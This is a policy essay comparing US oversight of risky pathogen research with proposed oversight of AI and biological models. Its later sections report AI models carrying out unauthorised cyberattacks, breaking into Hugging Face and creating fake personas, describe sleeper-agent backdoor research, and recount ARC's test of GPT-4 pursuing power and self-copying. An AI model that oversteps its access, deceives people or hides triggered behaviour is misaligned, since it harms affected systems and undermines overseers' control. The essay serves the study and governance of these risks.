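Few developers of biological models take precautions voluntarily. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath et al., 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, and fewer than 1.5% of them had any safeguards against misuse. The *Science* article had already argued that voluntary promises could not be enough. Society doesn't leave the protection of research volunteers or the handling of live Ebola virus to scientists' ethics alone. Academics who build these models are under pressure to publish quickly and often know little about biosecurity.

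Bloomfield and colleagues therefore proposed that national governments legislate. In the United States, a federal agency would have advanced biological models independently tested before release and could restrict them if the results justified it, with a presumption in favour of openness. Unlike the gain-of-function policies, the rules would apply whoever paid for the work. Companies already build some of these models, including Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and Bloomfield and colleagues expected industry's share of leading models to grow.

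They would have covered only two kinds of model. The first was trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The second used less computation but was trained on especially sensitive data that was not widely available.

The computing criterion is the weaker of the two. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, notes that AlphaFold 3 took about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. RFdiffusion took only about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, although it designs entirely new proteins, which is arguably the more hazardous ability. Both figures are far below 10<sup>26</sup>. Rivera concludes that capability thresholds track risk better, which supports the Johns Hopkins list, but also thinks that nobody has yet worked out in enough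 detail how these tools could lead to harm. The criterion based on sensitive data has since become a separate proposal.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them. They named the levels after the biosafety levels (BSLs) but disclaim any other connection, and data at BDL-3 need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

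| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though providers may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and limits on the amount downloaded |
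| BDL-2 | Host range, movement between species, stability and evasion of detection, in virus families likely to cause animal pandemics | Accredited users and stronger security |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion compared with known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, inside a secure environment with further checks |

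In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, already works this way. Scientists could train a model on the most hazardous data inside such an environment, but they couldn't remove the model's raw weights.

The levels control data because controls on a finished model are easy to undo. The developers of Evo, Evo 2's predecessor, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data and then published its weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. They used a benign virus family, but their work showed that the omission gave little protection once the weights were public. In later work, the same kind of further training improved Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. Computing power and code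 are also widely available, while good experimental data on pathogens take money and expertise to produce. If the most sensitive data are hard to get, releasing a model openly is less dangerous, so Bloomfield and colleagues present their scheme partly as a way to keep more models open.

The scheme covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. The authors also assume that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn it. They admit that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise well enough from ordinary sequences. Rivera raises the concern that the restrictions could hinder medicine, because vaccine developers need the same virulence data that could help someone enhance a virus. The authors would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a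 major outbreak.

The plan for enforcing the levels borrows from the pathogen rules and is meant to fix their flaws. Congress would set up a Pathogen Data Board to write rules for everyone, including companies without federal grants. NIH would not have the final word, because an agency that pays for research may not judge its risks objectively. Scientists would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The proposal also criticises DURC policy as too vague for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet its own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn something. Under the proposal, the board would later replace this wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities, but until it does, the proposal has the same weakness as DURC policy.

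More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in principle, which Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported as support for the framework. According to Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, the researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI, following a conference held 50 years after the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and the framework's levels came later.

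### Extending DURC to language models

The Johns Hopkins work is limited to biology. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) takes the DURC concept much further, rewording the NSABB's seven categories so that the "agent" can be a language model and the harm can be social or digital.

In their version, making an agent more harmful corresponds to using a model to write more persuasive disinformation or improve a cyberattack. Defeating immunity corresponds to evading society's defences against fake content, such as watermarks and fact-checking. A wider host range corresponds to a wider range of people who can misuse the technology, since models are cheap to copy. A more susceptible host population corresponds to a public that depends on AI-generated text.

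Some of these parallels are ingenious, but they are metaphors, whereas Pannu and colleagues' pairs describe the same biological result reached by different means. Their breadth is also a problem, because Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that all powerful generative AI research should count as DURC, and the category then no longer separates a few worrying projects from the rest.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis would reply that the label needn't lead to bans or even to rigid regulation. They see it as a way to share responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy the models, and users, and to show that politicians take the technology's effects seriously. Their practical recommendations are fairly modest and include standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, better training data, and watermarks on AI-generated text.

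Supporters of using the pathogen rules as a model also acknowledge its problems. Guidance on dual-use research of concern (DURC) asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard that was hard to apply in a laboratory. A language model's benefits are difficult to weigh because nobody designs it for one purpose. DURC policy is enforced mainly through government grants, which the big AI companies don't depend on.

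### Whether the approach suits general-purpose models

The Johns Hopkins paper argues for keeping four features of the pathogen rules: triggers based on outcomes, review before the work starts, scrutiny in proportion to the hazard, and freedom for most research. A critic could object that all four suit a model built for one biological task better than a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT. This objection is stronger for some features than for others.

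Outcome-based triggers fit a specialised model almost perfectly. Scientists built EVEscape, for example, to predict which viral mutations evade immunity, and immune evasion is one of the outcomes in the policy. Most tools are less obvious cases. Walsh and Gronvall point out that many more tools could be misused than were designed for work on pathogens, and that DURC rules traditionally govern how people apply a technology, not the technology itself. Pannu and colleagues answer that scientists have long used the same categories to decide what information to publish, which is closer to deciding whether to release a model. Their list also applies directly to general-purpose models, because one of its four priority outcomes covers guidance through laboratory work. It doesn't cover cyberattacks or autonomous action, for which AI companies also set thresholds, and the decades biologists have spent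 narrowing their concerns don't help with those risks.

Combining tools creates another difficulty. *From capability uplift to capability governance* treats AI for biology as a stack of data, models and other components, and is concerned with what they can do together. A chatbot that operates a specialised design tool may be more dangerous than either alone. Pannu and colleagues conceded in 2024 that categories taken from laboratory research would probably miss some such risks. They proposed judging each capability by the harm it could do in combination with others, which is sensible but makes the tests harder to standardise.

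Early review is the feature that transfers least well. Hanke and colleagues propose a risk-benefit review before anyone trains a biological model, if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern or plan to use data from BDL-1 or above. Reviewers would score the risks and benefits, consider whether a safer approach could deliver similar benefits, and recommend safeguards. As a last resort, they could advise against building the model. The timing matters because developers have to filter data before training, and they can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights.

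Review before training works when developers know what they are trying to build. Hanke and colleagues accept that dangerous abilities emerge unintentionally in general-purpose AI, and that tests and built-in safeguards are now the main way to reduce the risk. They object that people have copied this approach to biology, where it fits less well. For broad biological models, which fall somewhere in between, they would rely more on the training data and on how easily someone could modify the model. Reviewers could also agree if-then commitments with the developers, so that a worrying test result would trigger restrictions on access. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that most of the models covered by AI companies' capability thresholds would not be reviewed before training.

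The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require universities to review computational models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents. Hanke and colleagues hoped its replacement would go further. The replacement, released a month after they published, exempted computational biology.

Large AI companies can tighten safeguards in proportion to risk more easily than a university group that publishes its model's weights. Hanke and colleagues would match the safeguards to the risk, from leaving out some training data to letting only approved users work with a model in a secure environment. Rivera argues that controlled access is too expensive for most academic groups and not yet justified for current biological tools, and suggests that national laboratories host any high-risk ones. Large AI companies already run many of their models on their own servers, where they can monitor use,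 block dangerous requests and add safeguards step by step, as Anthropic's safety levels were meant to do.

Regulators can easily leave most biological research alone, since most biological models pose no substantial risk, according to Hanke and colleagues, and most biological data would stay at BDL-0. A general-purpose model is harder to exempt because it learns some biology in training. The *Science* article allowed for this by suggesting that regulators might one day have to evaluate models that can run laboratory experiments on their own, even if they weren't trained on biological data. Such a rule could cover every leading general-purpose model, but few companies build those, and several already test for dangerous biological capabilities. The rule would therefore add work for far fewer developers than a similar rule for academic biology would.

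## The case that the pathogen rules failed

Two groups of scientists have criticised the US pathogen rules for years. One thinks the rules let dangerous experiments through, and the other, mainly virologists, thinks they obstruct useful research. When the merged policy came out in May 2024, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, while others warned that restrictive rules would stifle valuable work without making people safer. Both groups complain of vague wording, which can let dangerous experiments through if the person applying the rules is careless, or obstruct useful research if that person is cautious.

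### The charge that oversight was too weak

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford and formerly at Harvard, has pushed for tighter rules since the dispute over the H5N1 papers. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, an essay from spring 2025, recounts an ethical argument he made in 2015 with Nicholas Evans and Meira Levinson. Traditional biosafety treats dangerous pathogens as an occupational hazard, but an escaped pandemic virus would endanger people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. The three therefore wanted to apply the principles that protect human research subjects, including the requirement that a study benefit society in a way no other method could.

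To meet that high bar, a virologist would have to show that an accident is unlikely, that the results would be useful, and that safer work, for example with weakened viruses or isolated viral components, couldn't answer the same question. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who sat on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wanted officials to concentrate on whether scientists should do such an experiment at all, before anyone argues about publishing the results, because the experiment itself can cause the harm.

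The P3CO framework's record gave these critics some evidence. The New Atlantis found no sign that reviewers had rejected any proposal outright. Two projects that began before the funding pause resumed, and reviewers approved a third with changes, though its funding eventually went to other approaches. These numbers are small and exclude any proposals that scientists dropped because they expected a refusal.

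The EcoHealth Alliance case is more troubling because the reviewers never saw the research. The nonprofit led federally funded coronavirus studies and passed some of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The studies fell outside both the funding pause and the P3CO framework. Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, suggested that this was because the virus had already adapted to human receptors, so experiments on its transmissibility didn't count as gain of function. Whatever caused the Covid pandemic, the rules did not require special review of a project that many people now consider an obvious candidate for such review.

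Critics also object to who makes the decision. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has long argued that the decision belongs with an independent agency that neither funds nor performs this research, and that the rules should have the force of law. Ben Snyder of Texas A&M University made a similar argument in Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight* (2025). He wrote that an agency that exists to fund science will tend to value scientific inquiry most, sometimes at the expense of safety and security.

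Most of these critics thought the system could be repaired. Lipsitch complained that the NSABB's first draft of new guidelines in 2022 "leaves a lot of things unaddressed" (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). In early 2023, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was among the scientists who lobbied for more aggressive controls (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). But when the final policy appeared in 2024, Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He said it was much clearer than the old guidance, although he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He, Inglesby and their colleague Anita Cicero then wrote that the policy would go a long way toward improving oversight (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024).

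### Borelli's version for AI

Joe Borelli, a consultant and former minority leader of the New York City Council, argues in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the government funded gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards and is now letting AI developers push ahead without clear restraint. He compares two recent incidents to laboratory leaks. In one, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and created fake personas.

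Borelli first demands mandatory reporting of adverse AI incidents, so that the government doesn't have to rely on companies' goodwill. He would also extend the president's executive order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. The Hugging Face case supports that extension, since a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. He wants the government to eventually be able to set "speed limits" on AI development, which he thinks is practical only if China accepts limits too. He rejects anything like the funding ban of July 2026, which he calls an "extreme approach" that would be wrong for AI.

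The history is the weak part of Borelli's argument. He treats gain-of-function research as the cause of the Covid pandemic, but the pandemic's origin is unsettled. According to The New Atlantis, mainstream scientific opinion favours natural spillover, while several federal agencies favour a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. Borelli also doesn't identify which rule failed or how.

The case for incident reporting holds despite these objections. If officials never learn of accidents and near misses, they can't tell whether a company's safeguards work, and that would be true even if Covid came from a market. The pathogen rules also contain a precedent that Borelli doesn't mention. Laboratories in the Federal Select Agent Program must report thefts, losses and releases. Snyder would add a non-punitive system for reporting safety incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation, where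 voluntary disclosure helps expose weaknesses before they cause a disaster. An AI law could combine the two by requiring reports of serious incidents and protecting employees who report smaller ones.

### The charge that the rules deter useful research

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) responded to the July 2026 policy nine days after its release. It supports robust oversight of pathogen research but objects that the policy combines broad definitions with high penalties. ASM says the policy does not clearly separate "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which the government refuses to fund, from "potential dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it may fund after review. Research that scientists have done for years while following strict safety rules might now count as dangerous.

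A scientist who can't tell whether the rules cover a project has good reason to drop it. The most careful scientists and universities will probably drop the most, since they take the rules seriously and have a lot of federal money to lose. The policy doesn't bind privately funded companies, and no US funding rule can control what another government funds in its own laboratories. The rules could therefore reduce research in well-run American laboratories and leave riskier work elsewhere untouched, which is the best reason to think that broad wording might do a good deal of harm without making anyone safer.

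How much is lost depends on what the research is worth. In a 2014 paper discussed in The New Atlantis, Arturo Casadevall, Don Howard and Michael Imperiale argued that knowledge of nature is a benefit in itself, apart from any practical use. They said this benefit is almost impossible to quantify but may be large enough to justify more risk. Their argument is hard to use in a funding decision, because a benefit that nobody can measure could justify almost any experiment.

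People who work in hospitals have made a simpler objection. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran said that existing safeguards already support safe science, and asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. Lipsitch's side could cite the EcoHealth studies as an example, but a new committee would have caught those only if the definition had covered them.

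Snyder, who favours stronger oversight, takes the complaint about paperwork seriously. He notes that federally funded scientists report spending more than 40% of their time meeting requirements, although that figure covers far more than pathogen rules. He warns that badly informed rules could slow low-risk work and turn safety into a box-ticking exercise. He also thinks that without scientists' cooperation, the government could enforce its rules only through draconian surveillance.

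Even Lipsitch worries about the wording of the new policy. He told *Science* that it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### How virologists lost the debate

According to The New Atlantis, virologists lost because they treated a political question as a technical one for specialists. For most of a decade, scientists argued about gain-of-function research in journals and government meetings that few other people followed. Virologists were politically active and advised policymakers, but they never made a forceful case to the public for doing these experiments or for making taxpayers fund them.

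Both sides often argued as if a good enough calculation of risks and benefits could settle the matter. At a National Academies workshop in 2015, Lipsitch presented his risk estimates. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, replied that he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Arguing about numbers can hide a disagreement about values, such as how much danger people should accept in return for knowledge. Experts can estimate how likely an accident is, but their training doesn't entitle them to make that choice for everyone else.

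Covid made gain-of-function research a public issue, and by then many people distrusted the scientists involved. Oversight had tightened gradually from 2011 to 2024. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a ban became likely within months, and virologists were sidelined. A longtime critic of the research told The New Atlantis that virologists had ignored the possibility of a second Trump presidency, much as they had played down that of a laboratory leak. The magazine's essay argues that scientists should have debated the goals of the research with the wider public and accepted compromises, which might have produced a more durable policy.

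Nobody can test that claim, because a pandemic that killed millions and a bitter partisan dispute over its origin might have led to a ban however well virologists had explained themselves. The account also describes a defeat for Lipsitch's side, which had used the same expert channels. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which Lipsitch had graded A minus, the day before it took effect. AI companies that set capability thresholds in long technical documents face a similar danger, because a threshold that only specialists have debated may not last once the public takes an interest.

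### What each group would put in place

ASM wants "a clear and detailed oversight process", though its statement offers no definition of its own. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training so scientists can do the research safely, rather than prohibit it. This approach would leave most decisions to people who know the science, but would do little to reassure anyone who thinks they have a conflict of interest.

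Critics on the other side mostly want an independent body. Snyder proposes a new federal authority that would approve research that involves or could create a pandemic pathogen before the work begins. Funding agencies would still judge the research's scientific merit, and less dangerous work would follow ordinary safety standards. As a concession to scientists, he would merge duplicate requirements and offer technical help from an office separate from enforcement. The authority would help institutions fix mistakes and reserve penalties for those that broke the rules repeatedly or were slow to correct a problem.

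The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a stronger body with a narrower job. Its Life Sciences Research Security Board would have nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could join. The board's decisions would bind agencies, which could not fund high-risk research without its approval. The July 2026 policy's board only makes recommendations to the funding agency, CIDRAP reported.

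Under the bill, applicants for federal life-science funding would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their project was high-risk. Anyone who knowingly gave a false answer could lose access to federal money. If a project became riskier than expected, the researchers would have to pause it within 24 hours and report the change within five days. The board would normally have 120 days to decide. It would weigh the likely benefits against the risks, consider whether safer methods could achieve the same result, and set minimum safety and security measures. In an emergency, an agency could fund the work temporarily if the board hadn't decided within 15 days. An annual public report would list the institutions behind the proposals and the board's findings, which would partly address Lipsitch's complaint about secrecy.

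The bill changes enforcement more than wording. Its list of 13 research outcomes closely follows the 2024 policy, and it keeps the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which critics have found too vague. But the board would have the final say on what the definitions mean, so scientists would no longer face a different interpretation from each agency. It is unclear whether the board could keep up, since agencies would have to notify it of every planned life-science award, and it could appoint at most 25 staff, with a budget of $30 million a year. The board would also have no power over research without federal funding, which is the gap that most concerns people who want to apply the precedent to private AI companies.

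The idea has support from both parties. Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* endorses moving final approval from NIH to an independent commission. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The bill has been on the Senate calendar since 17 September 2025. The official record on GovInfo (2025) lists no later action, and the House version is still in committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

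### The Select Agent Program as a better model

Another way to strengthen oversight is to copy the pathogen rules that already have legal force. Anderljung and colleagues had cited the Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent for licensing AI development. In *Catching bugs* (2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya examined how well the program works, using published evidence and interviews with three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

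A laboratory must register before it can possess any of the listed pathogens or toxins, and its registration covers only the agents named in it. The laboratory must also appoint an official responsible for compliance, write plans for safety, security and emergencies, and pass an inspection. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people who will have access. Inspectors return every three years before the registration can be renewed, and at least once in between, often without warning. Their checklists draw on the national biosafety manual, so advice that is optional for other laboratories is enforceable for registered ones. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the government can suspend or revoke its registration, and the laboratory must then stop using the agent at once. Serious violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

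The government has used these powers, suspending or revoking the registrations of 10 organisations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 were registered. Some experiments, such as certain work that could make a listed agent resist drugs, need separate permission. From 2014 to 2021 officials received 113 requests, found that 20 involved experiments of this kind, and denied 8 of those. The experiments differ from those that P3CO reviewers saw, so the refusal rates aren't directly comparable, but the denials show that American officials can refuse a laboratory permission for an experiment.

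Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the program has probably made the country safer. Their evidence that the government enforces the rules is stronger than their evidence that enforcement prevents accidents, and all three of their interviewees had worked with the program. The program's effect on research is also uncertain. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers who worked with select agents reported that the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. One interviewee described a colleague who faced a year's wait for registration. But a later literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the program had held back research.

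The program's main weakness is that it relies on a list of known agents. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that the worst biological risks come from pathogens engineered to be more dangerous, which such a list can miss. They also found no sign that the program tries to anticipate new threats. Proposals to base it more on risk have not been adopted, for reasons that remain unclear. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list of known dangerous pathogens but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous work on new ones. To get the licence, a laboratory must assess the risks and plan how to control them.

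For AI, they recommend a similar mixture. Developers would need a licence for high-risk development as well as for release. Standard checks would deal with known hazards, and regulators would assess other risks case by case. Government inspectors could do this work if they had good training and outside advice, though AI experts may be harder to recruit than biologists. The recommendations also include keeping the tests private or changing them often to make them harder to game, and considering slowing or pausing development where nobody can estimate a risk well enough. The program's legal powers therefore look more useful for AI than its method of deciding what to regulate.

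### Three separate charges

Critics of the pathogen rules often conflate three charges that each need separate evidence: that the wording was vague, that enforcement was weak, and that the rules are unsuitable as a template for AI.

When a rule is worded vaguely, competent people can't agree on which projects it covers. Better definitions or a board with the power to settle disputes might fix this. The vagueness would count against AI thresholds only if they have the same problem, for instance because AI developers also have to predict the results of work they haven't done.

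Weak enforcement has more to do with the choice of legal instrument than with pathogens. The government tied its gain-of-function rules to grants, while the Select Agent Program inspects and penalises some of the same kinds of laboratory under a statute. A legislature could give AI rules statutory force from the start. It would also need to make the wording clearer, because heavy penalties for breaking a vague rule would produce the problem ASM describes.

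ASM objects mainly to the wording of the pathogen rules, and Borelli objects to weak oversight. Both could be right even if the rules are a good template for AI, because vague, badly enforced rules could still contain a sound idea, such as describing dangerous outcomes in advance and reviewing the work before it starts. Whether the rules suit AI depends on how much AI development resembles pathogen research. If dangerous AI abilities arise in ways that no research proposal would reveal, even a precise and well-enforced pathogen policy could be a poor guide.

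## How far an AI capability resembles a pathogen experiment

Some people who study catastrophic risks think AI developers can learn very little from the record of pathogen oversight, whether that oversight succeeded or failed. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim (2024) concedes that comparisons between the two fields have inspired real policies, but he finds the differences much more compelling than the similarities.

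Manheim first compares what each hazard can attack. A pathogen has to get into a body, and human bodies change little, have evolved defences and are the subject of an enormous research effort. An AI system could do harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy, courts or politics, and few of these have proved robust. Societies also have more practice at limiting the damage from disease than from AI. Laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. By contrast, Manheim guessed that the field managing AI risk had at most a few thousand people and, optimistically, a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

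The last difference he identifies is in reporting standards. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom, but when he wrote, nobody had settled what counted as an AI incident or who should be told. This is now out of date, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents. His observation about personal risk holds up better. Researchers generally accept the rules for handling pathogens because the rules protect them from infection, whereas an engineer who sets up a careless test of an AI model faces no such danger.

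Several readers thought Manheim had oversimplified biology. Pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and one reader doubted that any immunologist would call immunology well understood. Manheim replied that biologists at least have accepted methods for finding out whether something works, even if they are expensive. AI developers, he said, can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it, and even after deploying it they learn little about how people might misuse it later. If he is right, this is a serious problem for capability thresholds, which depend on tests.

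Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more basic objection in the comments. He thought it meaningless to judge an analogy in general by adding up similarities and differences. Byrnes and Manheim, for example, are nearly identical in a conversation about the heart and blood vessels, but probably not in one about films. A difference counts against an analogy only if it undermines the particular point someone is using the analogy to make.

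Manheim answered that most people aren't so careful. He was happy for someone to say that Covid showed the need to intervene early against anything that grows exponentially, but he opposed sweeping claims, such as that AI needs to be regulated like pathogens, because they leave out all the specifics. He offered to add "often" to his title, which Byrnes called an improvement, so the two ended up fairly close.

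By Byrnes's standard, most of Manheim's differences don't affect the main lesson people want to draw from the gain-of-function rules. A hazard that can cause harm in many places is harder to contain once it is loose, but that doesn't determine whether officials can identify the most dangerous work beforehand. If anything, it makes identifying that work more valuable.

### What RAND took from genetic engineering

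*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It is more specific about which lessons might carry over.

Vermeer contrasts two attempts by scientists to restrain their own work in genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories in universities and industry observed the halt. The biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Four decades later, scientists called for a similar halt on editing human embryos to produce children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies anyway, and other researchers who knew about the work had not stopped it.

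Vermeer attributes the different outcomes largely to the degree of consensus. The biologists of the 1970s were a small community with a narrow set of technical safety questions, whereas embryo editing raised ethical disputes among far more people, with more money at stake. He concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the risks, and notes that many signatories of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause promptly ignored it. He allows that an incident that made the public aware of catastrophic risk might change this.

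The study is less useful for understanding the gain-of-function rules. Vermeer excludes synthetic biology and biological weapons, and he classes genetic engineering as a technology without dual uses, so he doesn't address the problem the DURC policies were meant to solve. He also thinks governments can control physical things more easily than knowledge or software. Genetic engineering nearly always involves cells or patients that an inspector can see, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

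He also does not treat genetic engineering as the natural model for the biggest AI companies. He suggests nuclear technology as the model if dangerous AI takes great resources to build and depends on hardware that governments can monitor, and genetic engineering if many people could build it. The companies that have set capability thresholds fit the nuclear description better, at least for now.

### A proposed experiment and a trained model

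Under the gain-of-function rules, a reviewer judges a proposal that states what the researchers want to do and why. The plan for a general-purpose AI model specifies data, computing power and training methods, but nobody can reliably predict from these whether the finished model will be able to break into a company's network. A capability threshold therefore mostly applies to a model that is already at least partly trained.

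People can overstate this contrast. Pathogen experiments sometimes surprise the scientists who run them, so the July 2026 policy also covers projects that reach a dangerous outcome without aiming at it. AI developers, meanwhile, often have a fair idea of which abilities a model will gain. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that developers train models heavily on code because they can easily check whether code works. Dangerous abilities therefore arrived earlier in cybersecurity than in biology, where someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. By now, developers should not be surprised when a model becomes skilled at cyberattacks, even if they did not intend it.

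The difference still affects when a review can take place. A virology reviewer can act before the dangerous organism exists. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Beth Barnes, who then led the team that tested language models at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), hoped that someone would similarly check whether potentially dangerous AI systems were safe before developers built them, and certainly before they went online. But for a general-purpose model, a check before training can only be a forecast. Tests during and after training give better evidence, though CSIS warns that even those cannot predict every risk. It recommends that government agencies buying such systems require repeated evaluations, including after any material change in a model's performance.

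A refusal also blocks more in AI than in pathogen research. If a funder turns down a gain-of-function proposal, the enhanced virus is never made, and scientists lose the answer to one question while the rest of the laboratory carries on. A regulator that forbids the training of a general-purpose model deprives the public of everything the model might have done, from drug discovery to bookkeeping, so a refusal before training is much harder to justify on a vague forecast. After training, a developer can take narrower measures, such as keeping the model private or giving it only to vetted users.

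If a developer declines to test a model for a dangerous capability, the model keeps whatever abilities it has and the developer knows less about them. This is the best reason not to treat every dangerous capability evaluation as a gain-of-function experiment. A rule that discouraged testing in the way the pathogen rules discourage risky virology could leave developers with equally dangerous models and less knowledge of what those models can do.

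Critics of gain-of-function research often ask whether a weakened virus would provide the same benefit with less risk. It is hard to find an equivalent in cybersecurity, because a model uses much the same skill to attack software as to repair it. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. A developer who trained that skill out of a model would lose the patches too. Developers of specialised biological models have more room to remove the hazard and keep the benefit, since they can leave out the most hazardous training data.

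But AI developers, unlike virologists, can leave the ability in place and change the conditions under which people use it, with instructions, filters and monitoring. After one of its research models attacked outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer infrastructure. The measured rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A reviewer who looked only at what a model can do, and not at how someone planned to run it, would miss much of the risk.

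### Research that creates dangerous models

One kind of AI research does begin with a proposal to make something hazardous. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes how researchers build models that misbehave in a chosen way to study how the fault arises and whether training can remove it. Biologists use "model organism" for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they study to learn about others. In "Sleeper Agents", one of the two projects Hubinger discusses, researchers trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour.

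The case for deliberately producing misaligned models is much like the case for gain-of-function research. A group at Anthropic argued in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that there was almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as a model deceiving the people training it. They proposed producing such failures in the laboratory before these appeared elsewhere, much as virologists do with influenza. A critic asked why supporters call these models "organisms" and not "blueprints", since a method for making a bad model is useful to anyone who wants one. This objection is close to the argument over publishing the H5N1 papers.

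Pathogen-style review would suit this research well because the scientists state their aim in advance and the hazard would not exist without their work. A committee could ask whether the team can answer the same question with a small, weak model and whether it should publish its training method. Shevlane and colleagues noticed the resemblance to pathogen experiments in 2023. But such projects are a small part of AI research, and most of the abilities that worry people come from ordinary commercial training.

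### Christiano's defence of testing

Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities fall somewhere between building a dangerous model and asking an existing one questions. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, often by giving it tools and turning off its safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC tested whether the model could gain money and computing resources and copy itself to new servers. Researchers told it to pursue power and carried out its commands one step at a time so they could intervene. In one exercise, the model dealt through a researcher with a freelance worker who didn't know about the test. ARC found the model ineffective at the tasks.

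Some observers were alarmed that anyone would run a test like ARC's at all. Paul Christiano, who then ran ARC, accepted the comparison with virology and wrote that the group had to handle the risk from "gain-of-function-like research" carefully. Given the details of the test and OpenAI's plans, he thought ARC's work was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than releasing GPT-4 was, let alone training its successor. He saw a larger danger in people underestimating a model and causing harm they hadn't foreseen. He expected the risk from testing to become tiny by comparison if testers actually managed it carefully. Careful management would matter more as models became more intelligent, or if testers took riskier approaches such as giving a model further training.

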